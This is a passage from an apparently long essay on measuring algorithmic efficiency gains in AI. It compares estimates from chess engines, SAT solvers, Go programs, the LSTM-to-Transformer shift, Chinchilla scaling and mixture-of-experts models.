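Still, the newer central estimates are mostly well above 3x, partly because the studies measured different things. The 2024 study measured the prediction of ordinary text and left out post-training. The later studies use benchmark scores, which developers can raise directly with reasoning training and well-chosen data. Some of the measured gains may come from tuning for the tests themselves. When Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading companies report with ones they don't, models appeared only slightly more capable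 on the reported benchmarks. The gap was equivalent to two or three months of frontier progress and was not statistically significant.

### How one threshold implies 30,000-fold a year

The highest slope in Scher's results belongs to models that scored at least 45 on the index. Fifteen models qualified, and six of them set successive records for low compute. The first was Grok 3, on 17 February 2025, and the last appeared on 10 September, 205 days later. Along the fitted line, compute fell about 330-fold in that time. To express this as a yearly rate, one has to assume that the same decline continues for another 160 days:

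$$330^{365/205} \approx 30{,}000$$

No developer reduced compute 30,000-fold. Part of the 330-fold drop also comes from starting with Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Without Grok 3, Scher's slope falls from 4.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. That is still roughly 3,000-fold a year, so the short window alone accounts for much of the overestimate.

Removing this one threshold, with Scher's other weights unchanged, lowers the headline weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median stays at 16-fold, which makes it the better summary of the twelve lines. Ho and colleagues describe an even more extreme case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that month to a year would give a 5^12-fold improvement, or more than 200 million-fold. Their own lines also depend heavily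 on the range of capabilities chosen. The yearly fall is 300-fold for models between 1.3 and 1.6 on their capability scale, but 10-fold for models between 1.4 and 1.7.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued in a comment on Scher's post that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were driving the results, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44-fold, the median didn't change, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned for benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data over time, and that reasoning models do more of their computation when they answer a question, which training compute doesn't include. Even so, Shah agreed that 3x is too low for the rate at which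 developers catch up.

Scher acknowledged that OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, but that no reliable estimate of its compute exists. The trend line would have had a gentler slope if it had started with o1 instead of Grok 3.

Shah and Scher ended up with similar forecasts. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the model known to have scored 65 on the index with the least compute, an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Shah predicted that a year later the lowest figure would be around 3 × 10^23, about 13 times less, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher also considered that quite likely. Both therefore expected the compute needed to match an existing capability to fall by close to Anson Ho's 10-fold, although Shah thought the forecast would overstate what he counts as algorithmic progress.

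### Better data or better algorithms?

A tenfold gain every year is hard to reconcile with how little the design of language models has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer methods would be nearly a million times as efficient. Both models are Transformers, though they differ in some ways, such as DeepSeek-V3 using only part of its network for each token. Anson Ho doubts that the design changes can account for a factor of a million. He suggests two other possible explanations. Some changes may save more compute as training runs grow, which would raise measured efficiency without any new invention, and better training data may also contribute.

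Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web text. They now remove most of it, adjust the mixture of sources and add text written by other models. Distillation also reduces the compute needed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute Google had already used to train BERT. But distillation can't explain all of the savings, because Ho and colleagues got their sixfold rate after removing the models they knew to be distilled. When they included those models, the rate was about fivefold.

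In an experiment from September 2026, researchers compared data and algorithms directly, using one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network) and the training settings. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was that of OLMo-2, an open model. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest was UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier.

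They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and compared recipes and datasets at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than on loss, which would have been a poor measure because each dataset has its own typical loss. They then calculated how much less compute each newer recipe or dataset needed to match the 2019 baseline.

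| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total saving at 10^19 FLOP | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Model recipe only | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both together | about 15x | 1.57x |

Data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, which is 3.2 times the factor of 3.7 for recipes. The total of 15 in the last row is the yearly rate compounded over six years, and it is well below 44, the product of the two factors. Once a developer has the 2025 data, the 2025 recipe seems to increase the savings factor by only about a quarter. One possible reason is that the better data lets much smaller training runs reach the baseline score, and modern recipes may have less of an advantage at that size. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement barely interact, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the compute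 savings can overlap even when the effects on scores add up, and a rate of efficiency depends on the savings.

The joint rate of 1.57x a year is far below the 3x of the 2024 study, and even further below 10x. The experiment's small scale could explain much of the difference. Its largest runs used about one ten-millionth of the compute of the largest commercial runs. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering probably helps it more than it helps a large one. Much of the work on recipes has gone into keeping very large training runs stable and fast, which doesn't benefit small runs. The experiment could therefore overstate the importance of data at the frontier and understate the total gain. It also left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which have probably contributed much of the recent progress.

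The results were also noisy. GPT-NeoX's recipe did worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, although it had done better with less compute. The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, presumably because the benchmarks mostly test knowledge of everyday English. The datasets might have ranked differently on a programming test.

### GPT-2 at a 600th of the price

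The cost of matching GPT-2 provides a check on these rates. With nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source code for training small language models, a developer can now match GPT-2 for about 1/600 of what OpenAI spent on its training run seven years earlier. The price fell 2.5-fold a year on average, but unlike a fall in compute, this includes the effect of cheaper hardware as well as better data and algorithms.

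One way to split the total is to assume that the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years. Over seven years, hardware then accounts for a factor of 2^3.5, or 11, and software for the remaining factor of 53. Another way is to start with software, using the 1.57x a year from the grid experiment. That compounds to 24 over seven years, leaving a factor of 26 for hardware, or a doubling every 18 months. Both columns below divide the software gain between data and algorithms in the same proportions as in that experiment, on a logarithmic scale.

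| Source of the saving | Hardware doubles every two years | Software gains 1.57x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 11x | 26x |
| Better data | 14x | 8x |
| Better algorithms | 3.9x | 3.0x |
| Product | about 600x | about 600x |

The total is much more certain than its breakdown. Counting the operations in the two training runs would settle the hardware row, but separating the effect of data from that of algorithms would require running GPT-2's training recipe on nanochat's data and nanochat's recipe on GPT-2's data. Better use of the chips probably adds little, since the fraction of peak speed that large training runs achieve has changed by less than a factor of two in six years.

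On either split, software improved by only 1.6-fold to 1.8-fold a year. This low figure deserves some weight against the estimates of 10-fold and more, because it comes from real training runs and nanochat's contributors have tuned their code for exactly this target. But GPT-2's level is now a very easy threshold, and the comparison involves no reasoning training. Erdil and Besiroglu also found slower rates at easier thresholds, so a rate for matching GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how quickly developers can match a recent frontier model.

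## What would older methods have needed to reach a new capability?

All of these rates start from a system that had already succeeded. To measure a capability gain, researchers also have to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same capability. They can calculate the number of operations required, extend the older method's scaling curve, or run the older method with far more compute than it originally had. Classical algorithms and games provide examples of all three approaches.

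### Counting operations on paper

When a problem has an exact answer, the compute an old algorithm needs follows from the algorithm's definition. In matrix chain multiplication, for example, a program has to multiply a row of *n* matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) and may start with any neighbouring pair. Every order gives the same result, but some orders need far more arithmetic than others, so the program first looks for the order that needs the least.

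Brute force works out the cost of every possible order. The number of orders is

$$\frac{1}{n}\binom{2n-2}{n-1}$$

which comes close to quadrupling with each extra matrix, and each order contains *n* − 1 multiplications whose cost the program has to work out. Dynamic programming finds the cheapest order for every short stretch of the row, stores it, and builds longer stretches from the stored results. It has to work out only (*n*³ − *n*)/6 costs.

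| Matrices in the row | Costs to work out, brute force | Costs to work out, dynamic programming | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43,758 | 165 | 265x |
| 30 | 2.9 × 10^16 | 4,495 | 6.5 trillion x |

If a computer can count the operations needed for a billion matrix products per second, finding the best order to multiply 30 matrices would take about 11 months by brute force and a few millionths of a second by dynamic programming. The extrapolation adds no error here, because the formula is exact at any size. The choice of brute force as the older method is again doubtful. A rule of thumb would also have found a reasonably efficient order, and dynamic programming saves much less compared with that.

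Savings this large are uncommon. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the exact methods for one problem. They compared methods by asymptotic analysis, which keeps only the fastest-growing term in the number of operations. Just under half the families had improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The fastest-improving families were ones like matrix chain multiplication, in which the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one polynomial time.

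The size of the problem also matters a great deal:

| Problem size | Median yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Asymptotic analysis can mislead if a new algorithm's step count grows more slowly with problem size but is multiplied by a huge constant. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. For problems of size one million, the constants made almost no difference. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception. As far as they know, nobody has ever implemented the methods that have been asymptotically best since 1990, because their constants are so large.

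### Extending the old method's curve

Hernandez and Brown considered this kind of analysis impractical for deep learning. Neural networks find approximate solutions, and the difficulty of recognising a photograph has no obvious measure like the length of a list. Researchers therefore have to extend the old method's scaling curve.

Board games are convenient for testing such extensions because a larger board makes the problem harder. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the largest runs used about 10^17 FLOP. Jones rated the networks on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to win about 64% of the time, and a player rated 400 points above is expected to win about 91%.

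Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until a network played perfectly. Perfect play needed seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved with each board added to the fit. Performance rose smoothly throughout, although Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some point, as if the network had suddenly learned a key idea. He cautioned that other games might behave differently, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that AlphaZero's playing strength also follows power laws in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers, although in some cases only partially.

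These experiments don't measure a capability gain, because Jones tested only one method, but they suggest how a large one could arise. AlphaZero needs 7 times as much compute for each step up in board size. Suppose the multiplier for an older method were 14. The older method would fall behind by another factor of 2 with each step, and by a factor of about 1,000 after ten steps. Small measurement errors also compound. If a researcher measured the older method's multiplier as 13 or 15 on the small boards instead of 14, the estimate of the compute it needs would be wrong by a factor of about two after ten steps.

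A smooth curve can also have the wrong shape. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes an example from speech recognition. Around 2000, the error rate of programs that transcribed broadcast news fell by a constant amount each time the training data grew by a constant factor. In 2003, Roger Moore, a speech researcher, extended these lines to estimate how much data would bring errors to zero. His estimates ranged from 600,000 to 10 million hours of recordings. But beyond that point the lines predict a negative number of errors, so the real curve must bend before it falls below zero. By 2012, Moore thought that progress on conversational speech, a harder task, was levelling off at an error rate of 20% to 50%. If the older methods had a similar floor, no amount of data would have brought their error rate below it.

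The old method may also look worse than it is because nobody scaled or tuned it properly. Hernandez and Brown cite a finding by EfficientNet's developers that enlarging image classification networks in depth, width and image resolution together is at least five times as efficient as cruder scaling. Extrapolating an older network with the cruder scaling could therefore overestimate its counterfactual compute by a factor of five or more. In a more extreme case, Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalization from ShuffleNet and the network didn't learn at all. Taken literally, this would make the compute-equivalent gain from batch normalization infinite, but they suspected that the network would have learned if they had chosen its starting values more carefully.

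### Running old chess engines on new computers

Researchers don't need to extrapolate for chess, because they can give an old program more time per move. Most of the compute is used to search for moves during play rather than for training, but the comparison works the same way.

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize for a test with two matches, described in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* In one match, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the tester reduces the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. This measures the saving at a level the old engine had already reached. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester increases the old engine's compute until it catches up. This measures counterfactual compute. Christiano expected the compute ratio to be larger in the second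 match, partly because programmers had designed the old engine for small computers. Adapting it to a large computer might remove some of its disadvantage there without any new idea about chess.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by a forum user called hippke, had already run something close to the first match. It limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a strong modern engine, could examine, and converted the results to the speeds of older computers. Stockfish 8 would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. IBM beat Kasparov in 1997 with a supercomputer that had 480 special-purpose chess chips. The newer engine saved at most two to three orders of magnitude of compute, and less on very slow machines.

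After Christiano's post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) tested how much more compute an older engine needed to match a newer one. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. This test measured counterfactual compute directly, though only for fast games. When hippke slowed the newer engine down instead, the two were equal at a ratio of about 27, based on just ten games, so the direction of the test made almost no difference over those eight years.

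This result can also be used to check an extrapolation. With eight times its normal compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points, or 63 per doubling. One rating list put it 379 points behind Stockfish 13. At that rate, closing the gap would take six doublings, or 64 times the compute. The Stockfish developers' tests, in which versions of the engine play each other, put the gap at 631 points, which would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the compute. The measured figure was 32 times the compute, so even over this short distance, the choice of rating source could make the estimate about 30 times too high.

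Over a longer period, the two directions gave very different results. When hippke slowed Stockfish 13 down to the level of Rebel 6, one of the strongest engines of the mid-1990s, Stockfish needed 800 times less compute than Rebel. Then hippke gave both engines the same amount of search on a modern server, about 200 times what Rebel had used on a computer of its day. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which puts it 941 Elo points behind. By hippke's estimate, the extra compute had raised Rebel's rating by only 274 points.

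This is enough for a rough estimate of what Rebel would need to catch up. A gain of 274 points from a 200-fold increase is about 36 points per doubling. At that rate, closing a gap of 941 points takes 26 more doublings:

$$2^{941/36} \approx 70 \text{ million}$$

| Engines | Level at which they are equal | Compute ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | The older engine's | 27x | Matches |
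| Stockfish 3 and 13 | The newer engine's | 32x | Matches |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | The older engine's | 800x | Matches |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | The newer engine's | about 70 million x | Extrapolation |

The last figure depends on an extrapolation over nearly eight orders of magnitude and could be wrong in either direction. Engines gain less from each further doubling of compute, so Rebel might need far more than 70 million times the compute, or might never catch up. But Rebel's original rating comes from a list published in 1996, and ratings from different periods may not be comparable. If that list had rated Rebel 200 points too high by modern standards, the extra compute would have gained it 474 points instead of 274, and the estimate would fall to about 35,000, which is still more than 40 times the ratio at Rebel's own level.

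Not all of this is a saving in compute. Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since version 12, and these ratios exclude the compute used to train it. The Rebel figure also covers some 25 years of improvements by many programmers. Each new leading engine may have had only a modest advantage over the one before.

### Problems that older solvers never finished

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers allow a similar comparison. A SAT solver looks for a way to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Grace reproduces a table by João Marques-Silva, who works on such solvers, showing how long five solvers from 1994 to 2008 took on nine problems. Marques-Silva stopped any run after 1,800 seconds.

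The earliest solver could not solve five of the problems that at least one later solver could. For each of these, dividing 1,800 seconds by the time of the first solver to succeed gives a lower limit for the capability gain over the previous solvers. Dividing that solver's time by the best later time gives the efficiency gain.

| Problem | First solved by a solver from | Capability gain | Later efficiency gain |
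|---|---|---|---|
| design_3 | 1996 | more than 458x | 23x |
| design_1 | 1996 | more than 52x | 314x |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | 2003 | more than 103x | none |
| fifo8_300 | 2003 | more than 33x | 1.4x |
| w08_15 | 2003 | more than 18x | 1.4x |

In four of the five cases, the capability gain was larger than the total efficiency gain that followed. The fifth case, design_1, is undecided because its true capability gain could be anywhere above 52. These cases come closest to directly testing Hernandez and Brown's claim, and on the whole they support it.

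They are also a small sample, and a favourable one, because Marques-Silva had picked some of these problems to illustrate how fast solvers were improving. Grace couldn't tell whether he ran all the solvers on the same computer, so faster hardware may account for part of the gain. For the three problems first solved in 2003, the table covers only five more years, which left little time for efficiency gains. If Marques-Silva had let the solvers run for a week instead of half an hour, the 1994 solver might also have finished some of the problems, and the whole improvement on those would count as an efficiency gain.

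Other tests leave out such problems on purpose. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compares solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer with solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer. It uses problems chosen to be difficult but not entirely out of reach for the old solvers or the old hardware. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the problems on which the old solvers would have needed the most extra compute.

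### The 1,000-fold guess for Go

None of these measurements directly tests Hernandez and Brown's guess that DQN would have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Three pieces of evidence bear on it indirectly.

Jones found that on a 9 × 9 Hex board, ten times as much training compute made up for about 15 times less search during play. At that rate, 1,000 times as much training compute would replace a search about 3,400 times as large. DQN doesn't search at all, so a factor of around 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the extra training compute it would need to make up for that. But Jones tested searches of at most 512 positions, on a much smaller board than Go's. Unlike DQN, AlphaZero also searches while it trains, so DQN would probably have needed more.

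The Go programs just before AlphaGo did search, by playing out large numbers of simulated games. According to Grace, doubling their compute added about 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. A 1,000-fold increase is ten doublings, so it would have added at most about 1,000 points. The 1,000-fold guess would therefore be too low for any of these programs more than 1,000 points weaker than AlphaGo, and too high for one only slightly weaker.

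A commenter on Christiano's post claimed the gap is much wider. KataGo, a modern Go program, holds a strong amateur rank on an online server while running on a single processor core without looking ahead. The commenter wrote that older engines can't reach this rank even on large computing clusters, but gave no source. If that is true, KataGo saves an enormous amount of compute during play, though this leaves out the compute used to train its network. The commenter credited most of the improvement to hardware that made large neural networks practical, and thought the algorithms were comparatively old. On that view, much of the apparent capability gain in Go would be a gain from compute.

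The guess of 1,000 is therefore believable, but the evidence also fits a figure ten or a hundred times larger. It gives less support to a much smaller figure, at least for a network that never looks ahead.

### Are large capability gains typical?

Chess and SAT solving provide seven comparisons between an old method and a new one at a level the old one had not reached. The Stockfish 3 comparison is the only one in which someone ran the old method until it caught up, which took 32 times as much compute. The five SAT figures are lower limits, and the figure for Rebel is an extrapolation. All seven concern the compute used to solve a problem or play a game, not to train a neural network.

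Seven comparisons from two fields can't show that capability gains are typically large, especially since people tend not to choose which fields to study at random. Grace warns that the algorithms with published records of progress are often the ones that improved fastest. She cites a report that credits better algorithms with a ten-million-fold speed-up in simulating magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995, and faster computers with a 1,000-fold speed-up. The report's purpose was to argue for more funding of large simulations.

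Chess may be biased in the opposite direction. Another commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess has a long and consistent record because programmers improved their engines through many small tricks, and nobody ever solved it with a single breakthrough. If one paper had cut the compute by 20 orders of magnitude, there would have been no progress left to measure, and so no such record.

Sherry and Thompson come closest to an unbiased sample, because they chose algorithm families from textbooks without regard to how much each had improved. If AI capabilities are distributed like those families, about half of new methods save almost no compute and roughly one in seven saves an astronomical amount. The average saving would then be huge even though the median was modest. AlexNet and AlphaGo are famous because they were breakthroughs, so they probably come from the top of that distribution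 and are poor guides to the rest of it.

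## Why can a new method's advantage grow with scale?

A method that later makes a breakthrough possible may save very little compute in the first experiments. The saving can grow as developers train larger models, even if nobody improves the method. The best-measured example comes from language models, where Transformers replaced LSTMs after 2017. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier tokens in the passage, an operation called attention.

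### Curves with different slopes

Suppose that both methods follow scaling laws with the same floor *E*, so that the part of the loss above it is *a* *C*^−*α*. If the old method uses compute *C* and the new one uses *C*_new, they reach the same loss when

$$a_{\text{old}}\,C^{-\alpha_{\text{old}}} = a_{\text{new}}\,C_{\text{new}}^{-\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

Solving for *C*_new and dividing *C* by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

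$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{a_{\text{old}}}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{new}}} C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute.

If the exponent is, for example, 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, the gain grows as *C*^0.2, so 10^5 times as much compute makes it ten times larger. A method that saves a factor of 2 at 10^17 FLOP would save a factor of 20 at 10^22.

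A difference of 0.02 matters this much because loss falls very slowly with compute. To halve the part of the loss above the floor, the old method needs 2^(1/0.08), or about 5,800 times as much compute. The new method needs 2^(1/0.10), or 1,024 times as much. Each such halving therefore multiplies the new method's advantage by about 5.7.

The result also depends on which method's compute *C* represents. The formula uses the old method's compute, but a capability gain is measured from the new method's compute, because the first successful run used the new method. The gain in the illustration then grows as *C*^0.25, so 10^5 times as much compute makes it 18 times larger.

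### Small LSTMs and small Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues estimated these exponents by training LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. They trained all the models on the same collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They tested a modern Transformer and a "retro" one with four components replaced by versions from around 2017. They then took the runs with the lowest loss for their compute, subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to each family. The last column below is calculated from the exponents.

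| Method | Exponent *α* | Constant *a* | Extra compute to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 31,000x |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 2,400x |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 1,700x |

The saving from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer depends heavily on where the comparison takes place:

| Point of comparison | Saving over the LSTM |
|---|---|
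| Loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the floor) | 7.9x |
| Loss of 4.4 (2.5 above the floor) | 29x |
| Typical compute of notable models in 2017 | about 77x |
| The same in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 352x |

The first three rows are for the modern Transformer. The last row is for a retro Transformer whose developers used an inefficient rule from 2020 to divide their compute between parameters and data. That row therefore understates how much compute the architecture could have saved with a better rule.

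Two other estimates for the period around 2017 are similar. Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold saving to the Transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated a 20-fold to 50-fold saving, using translation results from the paper that introduced the Transformer. A standard Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with 7.7 × 10^19 for an earlier system, and a larger Transformer used 2.3 × 10^19, compared with 1.2 × 10^21 for an ensemble. As with Seq2Seq, part of the ensemble's compute went into gaining the last few points. None of these estimates shows whether the saving kept growing after 2017.

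The experiments don't show why the exponents differ. Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that a Transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once. This makes training much faster on parallel chips, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it can't explain a saving in FLOP. A more likely reason is the LSTM's fixed-size memory. A weak model mostly learns which words often appear near each other, while a better one can also use information from much earlier in the text, which an LSTM may already have lost.

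A new architecture does not usually make the curve steeper. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the architecture or optimiser hardly affected the exponent. But they also cite work by Droppo and Elibol on speech, in which Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the LSTMs in that work were more efficient at small sizes, so a researcher with a small budget would have preferred the older method.

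### The smaller improvements since 2017

Language models have also gained many refinements that save about the same fraction of compute at every size. Gundlach and colleagues measured some of them by ablation, which means changing one component and checking how much more compute the model needs for the same loss. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most of the savings were below twofold:

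| Newer choice | Older or simpler choice | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05x |

The savings overlap, so multiplying the separate estimates together overstates the total. Their product, including the estimate for moving from an LSTM to a retro Transformer, implies that the modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but the measured saving was 7.9 times. An old component may do badly in a modern network partly because it doesn't suit the other parts, which makes its replacement look more valuable than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in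 a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T.

The overlap among the post-2017 changes alone is less certain. Their separate savings multiply to 3.55×. The fitted curves give a combined saving of only 1.33×, but comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×, much closer to the product. For the full step from LSTM to modern Transformer, comparing individual runs gives 5.9×, so the combined saving is far below the product of the separate savings with either method.

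Gundlach and colleagues treat the post-2017 changes as independent of scale because the two Transformers have nearly the same exponents, 0.089 and 0.093. But if that small difference is real, the saving would nearly double between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP.

### A better split between parameters and data

The other large scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divide training compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Under Kaplan's rule, ten times as much compute means 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens, while under Chinchilla's it means about 3.2 times as many of each.

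Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of following Kaplan's rule if Chinchilla's scaling law is correct. Their formula gives these savings for a developer who switches:

| Budget under Kaplan's rule | Saving from switching |
|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.1x |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0x |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18x |

At around 10^19 FLOP, the two rules give nearly the same model. With larger budgets, Kaplan's rule gives the model too little data, because tokens grow only as *C*^0.27. The part of the loss that comes from limited data shrinks as the number of tokens to the power −0.28, so it falls only as *C*^−0.076. Under Chinchilla's rule, all of the loss above the floor falls as *C*^−0.154. With these two exponents, the general formula gives a saving that eventually grows roughly as the square root of compute.

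The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule and later switched, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule they used. Kaplan's rule also shows the risk of extrapolation. It worked well in the range he had tested but wasted compute a few orders of magnitude beyond it. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models and partly to details such as leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. The LSTM curve could also be wrong beyond the range in which it was measured.

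### The reconstructed total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate how much more efficient language models were by 2023 than an LSTM. The shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to retro Transformer with Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6x | 12% |
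| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies. Better ways of splitting text into tokens might add a factor of 1.7 and better data a factor of up to 3, which would close most of the gap, but Gundlach and colleagues left both out as too uncertain. Even a perfect match would be weak confirmation, because Ho and colleagues' uncertainty interval spans several orders of magnitude.

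The larger figure that many readers know, 21,400-fold, comes from the November 2025 version of the paper, and Epoch AI's newsletter quotes it as "over 20,000×". That figure was for the larger compute budgets of 2025, around 10^23 FLOP. The same version gave 6,930-fold for 2023, so the revision roughly halved the 2023 estimate.

### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

Most of the 2.6 in the table is a twofold saving that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so developers can add parameters without adding many operations per token. Such models are hard to train well at small sizes, so the researchers took the factor of 2 from earlier studies and applied it at every scale.

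Newer measurements suggest that the saving grows with scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) presents a scaling law in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, grows with the compute budget. The law predicts a saving of more than 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP for a design that activates 3.1% of its experts. The researchers fitted it only to designs with savings below 6-fold, but it also predicted the savings of more efficient designs well.

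At the small end of the range, the saving factor can be less than 1, meaning the new method needs more compute than the old one. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models using 10 or 20 million parameters per token did worse than dense models when both were trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. With enough extra training, the mixture-of-experts models at the 20-million size overtook the dense ones.

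*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, argues from such results that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much of past progress depended on scale. It cites the 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP from another study. These two figures can't lie on one rising curve, because the larger saving comes at a hundredth of the compute. The saving grows with compute in each study, but its size differs between them, perhaps because they used different designs and compared them with different dense models.

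Some evidence also suggests that a new method's advantage does not always grow with scale. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Clark and colleagues found diminishing returns from routing as models got larger. But they kept the dataset fixed, which may have held back the larger models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies theoretical cases in which extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law and leave the exponent unchanged. In those cases, the saving would be roughly the same at every scale.

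The newer measurements deserve more weight for current designs because the training data in them grows with the budget. If the factor were 7 instead of 2, the reconstructed total for 2023 would rise from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, and scale-dependent changes would make up about 97% of it. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer designs may be scale-dependent but consider them outside their study period, which ends in 2023.

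### Savings that shrink with scale

Sanderson and colleagues tested scale dependence on two sizes of a GPT-2-style model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Before testing, they sorted improvements into "compute-dependent" ones, which should help mainly at large scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which should help at any scale. They trained each model for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size model needs to finish learning.

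| Change | Their label | Saving at 50 million | Saving at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| The two above plus FlashAttention | independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

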